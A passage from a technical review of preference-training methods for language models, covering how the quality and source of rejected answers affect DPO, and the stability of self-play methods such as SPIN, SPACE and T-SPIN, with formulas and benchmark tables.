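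Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, get such pairs with little extra work by reusing solutions that a teacher model produces during reinforcement learning. A checker has already marked these solutions right or wrong, and developers normally throw them away. DPO on these pairs improved some students but made weaker ones collapse, especially those that gave the chosen solutions a low probability. The final recipe first runs SFT on problems that the teacher always solved, then DPO on problems it solved only sometimes, starting with the easier ones. Averaged over mathematics and coding, this recipe matched ordinary distillation, in which the trained teacher writes a new set of solutions for the student to imitate.

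Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts*, drop the label on the whole answer. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student writes a solution and a teacher grades each token $y_t$ by comparing the probabilities that the two models give it after the same preceding text:

$$R_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{student}}(y_t)}$$

A token becomes more probable if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less probable otherwise. A sound step in a failed solution can therefore gain probability, which can't happen when DPO rejects the whole solution. Hwang and colleagues replace some or all of the student's solutions with those of a smaller, weaker model, which contain more tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student and its reasoning mode off, this raised the average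 over seven mathematics benchmarks from 48.3 to 56.3. With reasoning mode on, the gain over all 13 benchmarks was about 2 points.

They also tried to get the same effect from the student itself. Training with the student's normal samples as the rejected answers gave an average score of 42.9 on four benchmarks. Sampling at a high temperature raised the average to 43.8, and asking the student to reason like an elementary school pupil raised it to 43.9. Skipping three of its layers lowered it to 42.1. Solutions from the separate weaker model gave 46.3. Solutions from models stronger than the student gave worse results than the student's own.

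## Choosing how good the rejected answers should be

A judge or an answer check can identify the worse answer, but the developer still has to decide how much worse the rejected answer should be. With several samples per prompt, the developer can reject the worst one, an average one or a near miss. Published results on this choice seem to conflict: in some experiments the quality of the rejected answer hardly matters, while in others the gap between the two answers accounts for most of the gain.

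### The policy that minimizes the loss

Pan and colleagues work out what DPO would produce if training reached the minimum of its loss. Write $\pi_w$ for the distribution of chosen answers to a prompt and $\pi_l$ for the distribution of rejected ones. If each pair consists of independent draws from the two, the result is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

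SPIN's Theorem 5.4 is the special case where the reference model writes the rejected answers. The formula doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model. It favors answers that are more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones, whatever their quality.

Take an invented prompt with four possible answers: good, fair, poor and awful. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, and the chosen answers follow the distribution (0.60, 0.38, 0.01, 0.01). With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy depends on the rejected answers as follows:

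| Distribution of rejected answers | Good | Fair | Poor | Awful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly poor (0.05, 0.15, 0.60, 0.20) | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mostly awful (0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60) | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Nearly all awful (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Same as the chosen answers | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Pan and colleagues argue that worse negatives often make no difference because the chosen answers almost never include poor or awful ones. Both ratios are therefore close to zero whether the negatives are mostly poor or mostly awful.

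When nearly all the rejected answers are awful, the policy still learns to avoid awful answers, but it learns less about preferring good answers to fair ones. This is because the rejected answers no longer contain three times as many fair answers as good ones, as they did in the first two rows. If the chosen and rejected answers have the same distribution, every ratio is 1 and the policy doesn't change, however good the answers are.

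### Five tiers of quality

Pan and colleagues tested these ideas on Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented model that had been through SFT but not preference training. They gathered several answers to each of 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a conversation dataset. They scored the answers with a reward model and labeled five per prompt as best, high, medium, low and worst. Each benchmark score is an average of three runs.

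| Chosen over rejected | Average reward scores, UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2, UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2, Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best over high | −0.93 and −3.22 | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| Best over medium | −0.93 and −4.18 | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best over low | −0.93 and −4.90 | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best over worst | −0.93 and −8.54 | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| High over worst | −3.22 and −8.54 | 30.9 | 17.4 |
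| Medium over worst | −4.18 and −8.54 | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low over worst | −4.90 and −8.54 | 25.8 | 15.2 |

The starting model scored 12.7 on the same length-controlled measure. On UltraFeedback, using the second-best answer as the rejected example gave nearly 90% of the largest gain. Using the worst answer instead more than tripled the reward gap but added only 2.9 points, while improving the chosen answer from low-quality to the best added 10.7.

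Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rejected answer does not reliably predict performance, but in their UltraFeedback results, bad rejected answers worked slightly better. When the best answer was the chosen one, the worst tier of rejected answers gave the highest score on four of the five benchmarks, including 62.2 on TruthfulQA, where no other tier reached 60.

Improving the chosen answer while keeping the rejected one fixed also widens the gap, so these results mix two effects. The researchers built six more datasets from UltraFeedback to separate them:

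| Dataset | Chosen answers' average score | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| Same chosen answers, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| High quality, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| Same chosen answers, larger gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Low quality, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Low quality, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

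When the gap in reward between chosen and rejected answers was similar, improving the chosen answers raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers identical raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Per point of reward, the gain was 2.3 to 4.0 points from improving the chosen answers and 0.3 to 0.9 from widening the gap. Pan and colleagues also report that large-gap datasets scored 3.0 to 4.6 points higher than small-gap ones, but their chosen answers were also better.

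Other models wrote nearly all of these answers, both chosen and rejected; only a small experiment mixed in the policy's own. The tiers therefore test how good a rejected answer should be, not which model should write it. The chosen answers were also new to the policy, unlike SPIN's, so SFT on the best ones alone gave most of the gain, and rejected answers of any quality could add little.

### Weak answers over weaker ones

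*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* starts from the same Tülu 3 model but focuses on the gap in quality, or "delta", between the chosen and rejected answers. According to the hypothesis, training on a pair can improve a model even if the chosen answer is no better than what the model already writes, as long as the rejected answer is worse than the chosen one.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the chosen answers and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct the rejected ones, with no judge. DPO on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which was built with much larger models and GPT-4o as a judge, gave 63.0. GPT-4o rated the 3B model's answers 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for Tülu 3's chosen answers. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time, and relabeling the pairs with GPT-4o didn't raise the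 benchmark average.

Imitation can't easily explain such gains. In a separate test, the researchers removed answers by stronger models from UltraFeedback and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

Pan and colleagues' formula can explain how this works. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the source of the chosen answers 60% and the source of the rejected answers 40%. With only two outcomes and $\beta = 1$, the formula becomes a rule about odds:

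$$\text{new odds} = \text{policy's odds} \times \frac{\text{chosen odds}}{\text{rejected odds}} = 2.33 \times \frac{1.5}{0.67} = 5.25$$

Odds of 5.25 to 1 correspond to 84%, which is better than the policy or either source. If the rejected answers come from the policy itself, its odds cancel and the policy falls to 60%, the level of the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues argue that DPO can't be expected to produce answers much better than the chosen ones, but their main example is this special case. Pairing fixed chosen answers with the policy's own rejected ones only improves the policy if the chosen answers come from a better source, whereas pairs from two weaker models can improve it without one.

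*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* includes a small test of this difference. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its own answers as chosen and a 3B model's answers as rejected raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels, which amounts to fixed-chosen pairing with a teacher that is too weak, instead lowered the score from 63.9 to 63.2. SFT on the original model's own answers lowered it from 63.9 to 62.7.

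The paper also proves a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model is a vector of weights, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that vector and the true one. Training on the pairs moves the student's vector in the direction of the difference between the two teachers' normalized vectors. If $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the chosen and rejected teachers' angles to the true vector, this change has a component of $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$ along the true vector, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better, even if both are poor. The rest of the change comes from the teachers' errors, which in high dimensions rarely point in the same direction as the student's own. The student improves if training stops before it learns those errors.

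Such extrapolation can also go much too far. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two, it wrote 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. After training on pairs with equal numbers of headings, the average was 6.1. This result also shows a limit of another theorem by Pan and colleagues, which says that DPO doesn't change the probability of a good answer that is missing from the data. The theorem treats each answer separately, but a real network generalizes from one answer to others.

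The researchers trained the Tülu model on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, always using the larger model's answer as the chosen one. Performance rose with the gap between the two answers' GPT-4o ratings until the gap reached about 0.55 on the five-point scale, then leveled off. Improving the chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the Tülu model's own, and had little effect beyond that.

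Training the policy to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during these runs. The researchers suspect that when both answers are far better than the policy's, lowering the probability of the rejected one suppresses good behavior. This problem is specific to rejected answers that come from another source, because a policy's own answers can't on average be much better than what it already produces.

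### Choosing among the policy's own samples

When the policy writes the rejected answers, a developer can control their quality by sampling several answers and selecting one. In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 answers per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and scored them with a reward model. They always used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one, and rejected either the lowest-scoring answer or a random one from the 15 that weren't preferred.

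| Prompts | Rejected answer | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness data | Worst | 5.34 | 72.48 |
| Anthropic helpfulness data | Random | 5.07 | 70.00 |
| WebGPT | Worst | 5.24 | 69.17 |
| WebGPT | Random | 5.04 | 69.90 |

Pan and colleagues cite these results as evidence that rejecting a random answer and rejecting the worst answer perform similarly, while Khaki and colleagues prefer rejecting the worst. The AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 2.6 points, so they don't show which choice is better. On MT-Bench, the models trained with random negatives scored lower both times and fell below the starting model's 5.12. Khaki and colleagues suggest that a random negative is sometimes a good answer, which makes training noisy.

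Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, compared more positions in the reward distribution. They sampled 200 answers per prompt from each of four 7B and 8B models, and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the reward scores for each prompt. They picked the answers closest to $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$, and the lowest- and highest-scoring answers, and trained each of the four models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings. None of the 84 resulting models did worse than its starting point.

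They repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with these length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates:

| Rejected answer | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: $\mu + 2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| $\mu$ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.42 | – |

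Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the answer that scores two standard deviations below the mean ($\mu - 2\sigma$). But when the chosen answer is the highest-scoring one, rejecting an answer with an average score works almost as well. Results are much worse when the rejected answer scores close to the chosen one or is the very worst of hundreds.

The usual practice of pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one lowers the win rate when the number of samples is large. The win rate was 45.23 with five samples, 46.88 with 20, 42.98 with 60 and 42.01 with 400. These pairs also had the lowest training loss of the datasets the researchers compared, which they take as a sign of overfitting. They also argue theoretically that a very large gap in reward saturates the loss. This is only an analogy, because the DPO loss contains the implicit reward rather than the reward model's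 score.

A simpler explanation is that the lowest-scoring of 400 samples is often broken text, which the policy can learn to avoid without learning anything about good answers. Cho and colleagues showed that the DPO loss can keep falling just because the rejected answer's probability goes to zero.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the conflict arises because the experiments cover different ranges of quality gaps between chosen and rejected answers. Xiao and colleagues' scores rise steeply as the rejected answer drops from $\mu + 2\sigma$ to $\mu$, change little down to $\mu - 2\sigma$, and fall when the rejected answer is the worst of 400. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports the same rise and plateau on a different scale. Pan and colleagues' gaps were probably already on the plateau. Their worst tier was also the worst of only a handful of answers, so it may not have been bad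 enough to lower scores.

Khaki and colleagues' results also fit this pattern. If reward scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 answers is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above a randomly chosen one of the others, and 3.5 above the worst. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, models trained on pairs about two standard deviations apart scored between 42 and 47 when the rejected answer was at or above the mean. Models trained on pairs further apart scored 48 to 51, excluding pairs that rejected the lowest-scoring answer. Choosing the rejected answer at random therefore gave a gap close to the smallest at which scores level off.

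The disagreement over the chosen answer's quality partly reflects what the benchmarks measure. AlpacaEval 2 scores varied widely in both groups' experiments. Models trained on three datasets from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, all with weak chosen answers, scored 15.8, 24.9 and 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, while their averages over all 11 benchmarks ranged only from 59.3 to 63.4. When Pan and colleagues improved the chosen answers from the low tier to the best, AlpacaEval 2 rose by 10.7 points but GSM8K by only 1.1. Better chosen answers seem to matter most for the style and helpfulness that AlpacaEval 2 rewards.

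A single quality score also doesn't capture everything that makes a negative useful. In the 2026 programming experiments by Cai and colleagues, every rejected program failed a test, so a pass-or-fail check would rate them all the same. Yet a 14B model's score rose from 59.73 to 63.28 as the share of negatives from a 1B model, instead of the original 14B model, increased from zero to 100%. When the researchers selected negatives by likelihood, they kept only prompts where the candidates passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths. Unlikely candidates still worked better, so their advantage doesn't come from being more wrong.

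In their other controls, rejected programs reassigned to other prompts worked better than gibberish for all four model sizes, by up to 1.28 points. Programs with shuffled tokens also beat gibberish for all four, by up to 0.73 points. The policy apparently learns from the general character of faulty code as well as from the specific error.

*Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) gives a reason for caution about choosing rejected answers arbitrarily. It used randomly selected wrong options from medical exam questions. DPO ended 8 points below SFT for Phi-3-mini and 14 below for Qwen2.5-7B, but 7 above it for Llama-3.2-3B, which had the least prior knowledge. The paper attributes the losses to a lack of near misses, but Cai and colleagues found the reverse for code. The study was small, using one GPU and training on one example at a time, so the difference may have other causes.

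Tsai and colleagues tested the gap directly in Direct Nash Optimization by requiring the judge's scores for the chosen and rejected answers to differ by a minimum margin, which they varied from 1 to 5 points. The win rate changed by at most 2.4 percentage points, which could be noise. A five-point margin also discards most pairs and leaves only rejected answers near the bottom of the scale, so the loss of data could offset any benefit from a wider gap.

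### Sampling temperature

Temperature affects the average quality of the samples and how much they vary. At a low temperature the samples may be too alike to form useful pairs, while a high temperature produces more broken text. Xiao and colleagues sampled at 0.8, Khaki and colleagues at 1 and Pan and colleagues at 0.6, but none of them compared temperatures. The closest comparison is Hwang and colleagues' experiment with on-policy distillation, where a high temperature raised the average score by only 0.9 points.

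A temperature between 0.8 and 1 is a reasonable starting point, but not a tested optimum. A higher temperature may help if most samples for a prompt score about the same, and a lower one may help if the rejected answers are mostly garbled. Fixed-chosen pairing is a special case, because the pushes from fresh negatives cancel only if the policy samples them at temperature 1 from its full distribution.

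Khaki and colleagues also use "temperature" for a parameter $\tau$ that is unrelated to sampling. They divide the reward gap by $\tau$, then apply a threshold to choose which pairs to keep.

### Number of samples

If the policy writes both answers, choosing them from five samples works much better than choosing them from two. Xiao and colleagues paired the best sample with the worst, which raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate from 23.75% to 31.86% with two samples and to 45.23% with five. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2's win rate rose from 17.63% to 21.97% with two samples and to 30.96% with five.

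Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the best of all the samples as the chosen answer and the worst of a random five as the rejected one, so that samples beyond five go towards finding a better chosen answer. With 400 samples, this rule scored 49.1, compared with 42.0 for pairing the best and worst of all 400. Scores improved up to 200 samples for three of the four models, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score declined slightly after 100.

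They describe the worst of five answers as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$. For a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, closer to $\mu - \sigma$. The difference is unimportant because of the plateau, and with the $\mu - 2\sigma$ rule, adding samples doesn't make the rejected answers more extreme.

When a teacher writes the chosen answer, drawing more samples from the policy can only change the rejected answer. One sample is a sensible default while the teacher is clearly better than the policy. As the policy catches up, a random sample will more often be too close in quality to the teacher's answer, so it makes sense to draw about five and use the worst as the rejected answer. This is an inference from Xiao and colleagues' results, since their chosen answers came from the policy rather than a teacher.

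### Near-duplicates and small gaps

A pair of identical answers contributes nothing to the DPO gradient, and a pair of equally good answers mostly teaches the model incidental differences. The evidence supports filtering out both kinds of pair by score. Khaki and colleagues keep a pair if $\sigma(\text{gap}/\tau)$ exceeds a threshold, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the gap is the difference between the two answers' rewards. With $\tau = 1$, thresholds of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 correspond to gaps of 2.2, 1.7 and 1.4 reward points.

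On the Anthropic prompts, these thresholds gave AlpacaEval scores of 73.75, 74.17 and 79.67. On WebGPT with the same reward model, the scores were 71.91, 74.92 and 67.56. Loosening the filter from 0.85 to 0.80 roughly doubled the number of pairs in both datasets, but it raised the score on the Anthropic prompts and lowered it on WebGPT. A threshold in reward points doesn't transfer to a reward model with a different scale, so the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt is a safer unit.

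There is less evidence for filtering by wording. *Q-Reflector* removes duplicates from five samples per input and keeps at most two rejected answers, but doesn't measure the effect. Removing exact copies is harmless and stops a frequent mistake from filling the dataset. It is riskier to remove answers merely because they resemble the chosen one, since a pair of solutions that differ only in one wrong step can be very informative.

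If a prompt yields only near-duplicates or trivial failures, the prompt may be the problem. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) finds that vague instructions lower the scores of both the best and the worst samples, and argues for rewriting the instructions before sampling. Rewriting them raises the quality of the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, which fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that the very worst rejected answers are poor training data.

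## Keeping repeated rounds stable

Rejected answers that help in one round can stop helping in later ones. From the second round on, earlier training has changed the model that writes them, so any damage from one round carries over into the data for the next.

### How later rounds fail

The original SPIN run improved in each of its four rounds, but other runs peaked earlier. Wang and colleagues ran SPIN for five rounds on two 7-billion-parameter models as a baseline for their own method, SPACE. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, did the same for a method called T-SPIN. The table gives SPIN's average over ten benchmarks, eight of which the two papers share:

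| SPIN baseline | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPACE paper | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Zephyr-7B, SPACE paper | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| Mistral-7B, T-SPIN paper | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN paper | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |

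The evidence that SPIN stops improving by about the third round is stronger than the evidence that it gets worse. The declines after the peak are only 0.5 to 1.3 points, and the runs are noisy. After two rounds of SPIN from the same Mistral model, the GSM8K score is 32.85 in one paper and 39.67 in the other. The two Zephyr runs also aren't fully independent, because their third-round scores are identical on all eight shared benchmarks.

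Wang and colleagues found that SPIN's first round also made the dataset's answers, which are the chosen ones, less likely than they were at the start. Their implicit reward fell, but the rejected answers' reward fell faster, so the margin between the two grew. On Zephyr-7B, Wang and colleagues found that the chosen answers were on average more likely than the rejected ones in the first round but less likely in the second and third. In nearly half of the second round's training pairs, the chosen answer had the higher implicit reward but the lower likelihood.

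They call this a misalignment between training and generation, since a model generates text according to likelihood, not implicit reward. The DPO loss permits it, as the invented pair in the first section showed. But even if the policy matched the dataset perfectly, the chosen answer would be the less likely one half the time, because both answers would be draws from the same distribution, so the count of nearly half is not alarming in itself.

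The reversed average is more informative, because a perfect match would give an average difference of zero. The reversal could mean that the policy's own answers are shorter or less varied than the dataset's. A steady fall in the chosen answer's likelihood is the clearest warning, because the squeezing effect can move the lost probability to text that appears in no pair.

### Does the loss become a constant?

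Both papers explain SPIN's instability the same way. When the policy writes exactly the dataset's answer, the two implicit rewards in the pair are equal and cancel, so the loss is $\log 2$ whatever the model's weights are. The papers conclude that every policy is then optimal and that the loss stops guiding training as the policy's answers approach the dataset's.

The argument is correct for two identical strings, but it doesn't extend to two identical distributions. A policy that matches the dataset still draws its answer independently, and a long answer will almost never be the same as the dataset's. By the convexity argument behind Theorem 5.2 (Jensen's inequality), no policy can then bring the expected loss below $\log 2$. Only the unchanged policy reaches this minimum, because the logistic loss is strictly convex and reaching it requires the two implicit rewards to be equal in every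 possible pair, which means that no probability has changed.

The minimum is very shallow, however. For small changes, the loss is approximately

$$\log 2 + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\text{Var}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right]$$

Suppose the policy and the dataset both give three answers the probabilities (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), and an update moves the policy to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The loss rises by 0.0001 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by 0.26 at $\beta = 5$, about 2,000 times as much.

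Each pair of different answers still contributes a gradient with the full starting weight of one half. These gradients cancel over infinitely many pairs, but a SPIN round has only one pair per prompt and trains on each pair twice. The policy can therefore lower its training loss by memorizing which string came from the dataset, and $\beta = 0.1$ does little to prevent this. This makes the training signal weak and noisy near the data distribution, which is a different problem from the loss having no minimum.

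These runs also probably never got close to the data distribution. In the second round on Zephyr-7B, the model trained with SPIN still gave the chosen answers clearly higher rewards than the rejected ones, which it would not have learned from a constant loss. Other causes are at least as plausible. The exact-round formula predicts overshooting whenever $\beta$ is below 1/2 and training goes far enough. Li and colleagues blame the fact that SPIN's implicit reward is unbounded. They measured a gradient norm near $10^4$ at the start of SPIN training that soon fell to around $10^{-4}$, so a few early updates may account for most of the change in the model.

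Pairs with identical chosen and rejected answers do matter when answers are short. In *FormulaSPIN*, Xie (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write spreadsheet formulas. After SFT, the model already reproduced the reference formula exactly on about 68% of test questions, so many self-generated pairs would contain two identical formulas. Xie drops these pairs.

A second problem is that a different formula may be equally correct. SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 give the same result, and plain SPIN may reward one of them in one pair and penalize it in another. Xie runs each formula and multiplies its pair's loss by a weight:

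| The policy's formula | Weight |
|---|---|
| Runs but gives the wrong result | 1 |
| Gives the right result in a different form | 0.25 × the share of such formulas among the retained pairs |
| Fails to run, or matches the reference exactly | 0 |

The penalty on correct alternatives is therefore small while wrong results are common, and grows as wrong results become rare. Exact matches rose by 1.9 percentage points in the first round and by 6.7 points over four rounds, to 74.9%. The gains shrank in the later rounds. Xie also copied the original SPIN schedule for $\beta$.

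### Bringing back older policies

The simplest repair takes the negatives from more than one policy, as the original SPIN run did from its second round on. Alami and colleagues tested this and added a change to the reference model. Write $\pi_0$ for the starting model. Their reference is a geometric mixture,

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)^{a}\;\pi_0(y \mid x)^{1-a}$$

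which is equivalent to splitting the KL penalty between the two models in the proportions $a$ and $1-a$. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\hat r_a(y_w) - \hat r_a(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r_a(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)^{a}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)^{1-a}}$$

The mixture's normalizing constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the comparison between the two answers. Training requires one extra set of log-probabilities, from the starting model. The rejected answers $y_l$ come equally from the last $h$ policies. Setting $h$ to infinity includes every earlier policy, a scheme that game theorists call fictitious play.

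Alami and colleagues trained gemma-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model, for three rounds with $a = 0.95$. Below 0.8, the model stayed too close to its starting point to improve much. Their six-benchmark averages were:

| Source of negatives | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy only ($h = 1$) | 46.63 | 46.57 | 46.69 |
| Last two policies ($h = 2$) | 46.65 | 47.19 | 47.60 |

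Mixing is ahead by 0.91 points after three rounds, and more than half of that comes from GSM8K, where it scored 21.23 against 18.12. The first round gives an idea of the noise, because the two settings are the same procedure when only the starting model exists, yet their GSM8K scores already differ by 1.1 points. Fictitious play helped with writing, humanities and science questions on MT-Bench but slightly lowered reasoning when combined with the geometric mixture.

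The researchers also tried sampling the negatives from the geometric mixture itself, so that their source would match the reference model. Sampling from this mixture is difficult because mixing two distributions over whole answers isn't equivalent to mixing them token by token. They trained a separate sampler to approximate the mixture using GFlowNet fine-tuning, but performance declined from the second round on.

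In theory, neither change fixes overshooting. For small gaps between the policy and the dataset, exact rounds with negatives from two policies still converge only if $\beta$ is above 1/2. With the geometric reference and the latest policy's negatives, the threshold is $1/(1+a)$, or about 0.51 at $a = 0.95$. The pull towards the starting model also stops the policy from fully matching the dataset. With the same $a$ and $\beta = 1$, about 5% of the original log-probability gap would remain after the policy settles. If mixing negatives helps, the reason is more likely that varied negatives are harder to memorize, or that old mistakes stay in the data.

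### SPACE: scoring each answer separately

SPACE, which appeared in December 2025, replaces the comparison within a pair with two separate classifications. The policy learns to label each answer as real (from the dataset) or generated, as in noise-contrastive estimation. Let $r(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$, and let $\mu$ be the number of generated answers per real one. The loss is

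$$L_{\text{SPACE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_w) - \log\mu\big) + \mu\,\log\sigma\big(\log\mu - r(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

By Bayes' rule, a given answer is real with probability $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}} + \mu\,\pi_{\text{old}})$, while the model's estimate is $\pi_\theta/(\pi_\theta + \mu\,\pi_{\text{old}})$. Training moves the estimate towards the true probability, and the two are equal when $\pi_\theta = p_{\text{data}}$, so one round of exact optimization reaches the data distribution. A policy that already matches the dataset stays unchanged. Wang and colleagues present this stability as an advantage over SPIN, but SPIN's Theorem 5.2 gives the same guarantee.

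The difference matters in practice when both probabilities fall. Suppose the chosen answer has lost 2 units of log-probability and the rejected one has lost 30. With $\beta = 0.1$, SPIN's margin is 2.8 and the pair gets a weight of only 0.06, so SPIN does little to restore the chosen answer's probability. SPACE has a separate term for the chosen answer, with a weight of $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. In Wang and colleagues' training curves, the chosen answers' reward rose in SPACE's first round and then hovered around zero, while the rejected answers' reward kept falling.

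SPACE also has no $\beta$, which amounts to setting it to 1 and could account for part of its stability. In the three-answer example above, moving a matched policy to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) raises the SPACE loss by 0.0124. The SPIN loss rises by only 0.0001 at $\beta = 0.1$, but by 0.0122 at $\beta = 1$, almost the same as for SPACE. A fair test of separate classification therefore needs SPIN at $\beta = 1$ as a control.

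On Mistral-7B, SPACE raised the ten-benchmark average from 48.42 to 52.43 over five rounds, improving it every round, while SPIN peaked at 49.33. Three benchmarks account for about three quarters of SPACE's gain: IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions (23.63 to 35.90), TruthfulQA (42.62 to 51.86) and GSM8K (37.68 to 46.02). SPACE's lead was smaller on Zephyr-7B, which had already been through SFT on the same collection. SPACE raised that model's average from 44.88 to 49.00, while SPIN peaked at 48.25.

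Wang and colleagues also built self-play versions of IPO and SimPO, two other losses that compare the answers within a pair. On Mistral-7B, their best averages were 48.54 and 49.36, respectively. The SimPO version scored best in its last round, which doesn't fit the claim that such losses peak early, but a jump from 30 to 39 on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, explains the late peak.

Fresh negatives proved useful in SPACE. When the researchers kept training on the first round's negatives for more passes, the score leveled off below what a second round achieved. They also varied the number of generated answers per prompt:

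| Generated answers per real one | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Hours per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 51.25 | 51.80 | 51.83 | 11.3 |
| 7 | 51.06 | 51.67 | 51.75 | 18.4 |

On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, two rounds with one answer per prompt take 8 hours and score higher than a single round with three answers per prompt, which takes 11 hours. By the third round, the extra answers make no difference.

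### T-SPIN: keeping the first answers and dropping the reference

T-SPIN, from January 2026, changes two things. Each training item has a third answer, $y_0$, which the starting model wrote before the first round. The loss also uses plain log-probabilities, with no reference model:

$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\Big(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\Big) + \gamma\,\ell\Big(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

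The first term trains the model to favor the dataset's answer over the current policy's. The second trains it to favor the current policy's answer over the starting model's, which partly offsets the first term's push against $y_l$. The defaults are $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ (the paper calls $\gamma$ beta). In the first round $\gamma$ is zero, because $y_l$ and $y_0$ come from the same model.

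Wang and colleagues intend the second term to provide a signal after the first has faded. In their printed example, the answers being compared are easy to tell apart. When asked for a thank-you card to an organization, the starting model listed ten questions, such as what the organization's mission was. By the third round, the model wrote a proper letter.

T-SPIN removes the reference model by replacing SPIN's KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, the spread of the policy's distribution. The optimal policy for a scoring function $f$ is then $\pi \propto \exp(f/\alpha)$, and choosing $f = \alpha\log\pi_\theta$ makes the trained policy optimal for its own scoring function, as in SPIN. The loss now depends directly on which answer is more likely. In the first section's example, the chosen answer has a log-probability of −118 and the rejected answer −92. The SPIN loss for that pair was 0.513,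 but T-SPIN's first term is 26, and it keeps pushing until the chosen answer is more likely. In the experiments, the chosen answers stayed more likely on average in every round plotted.

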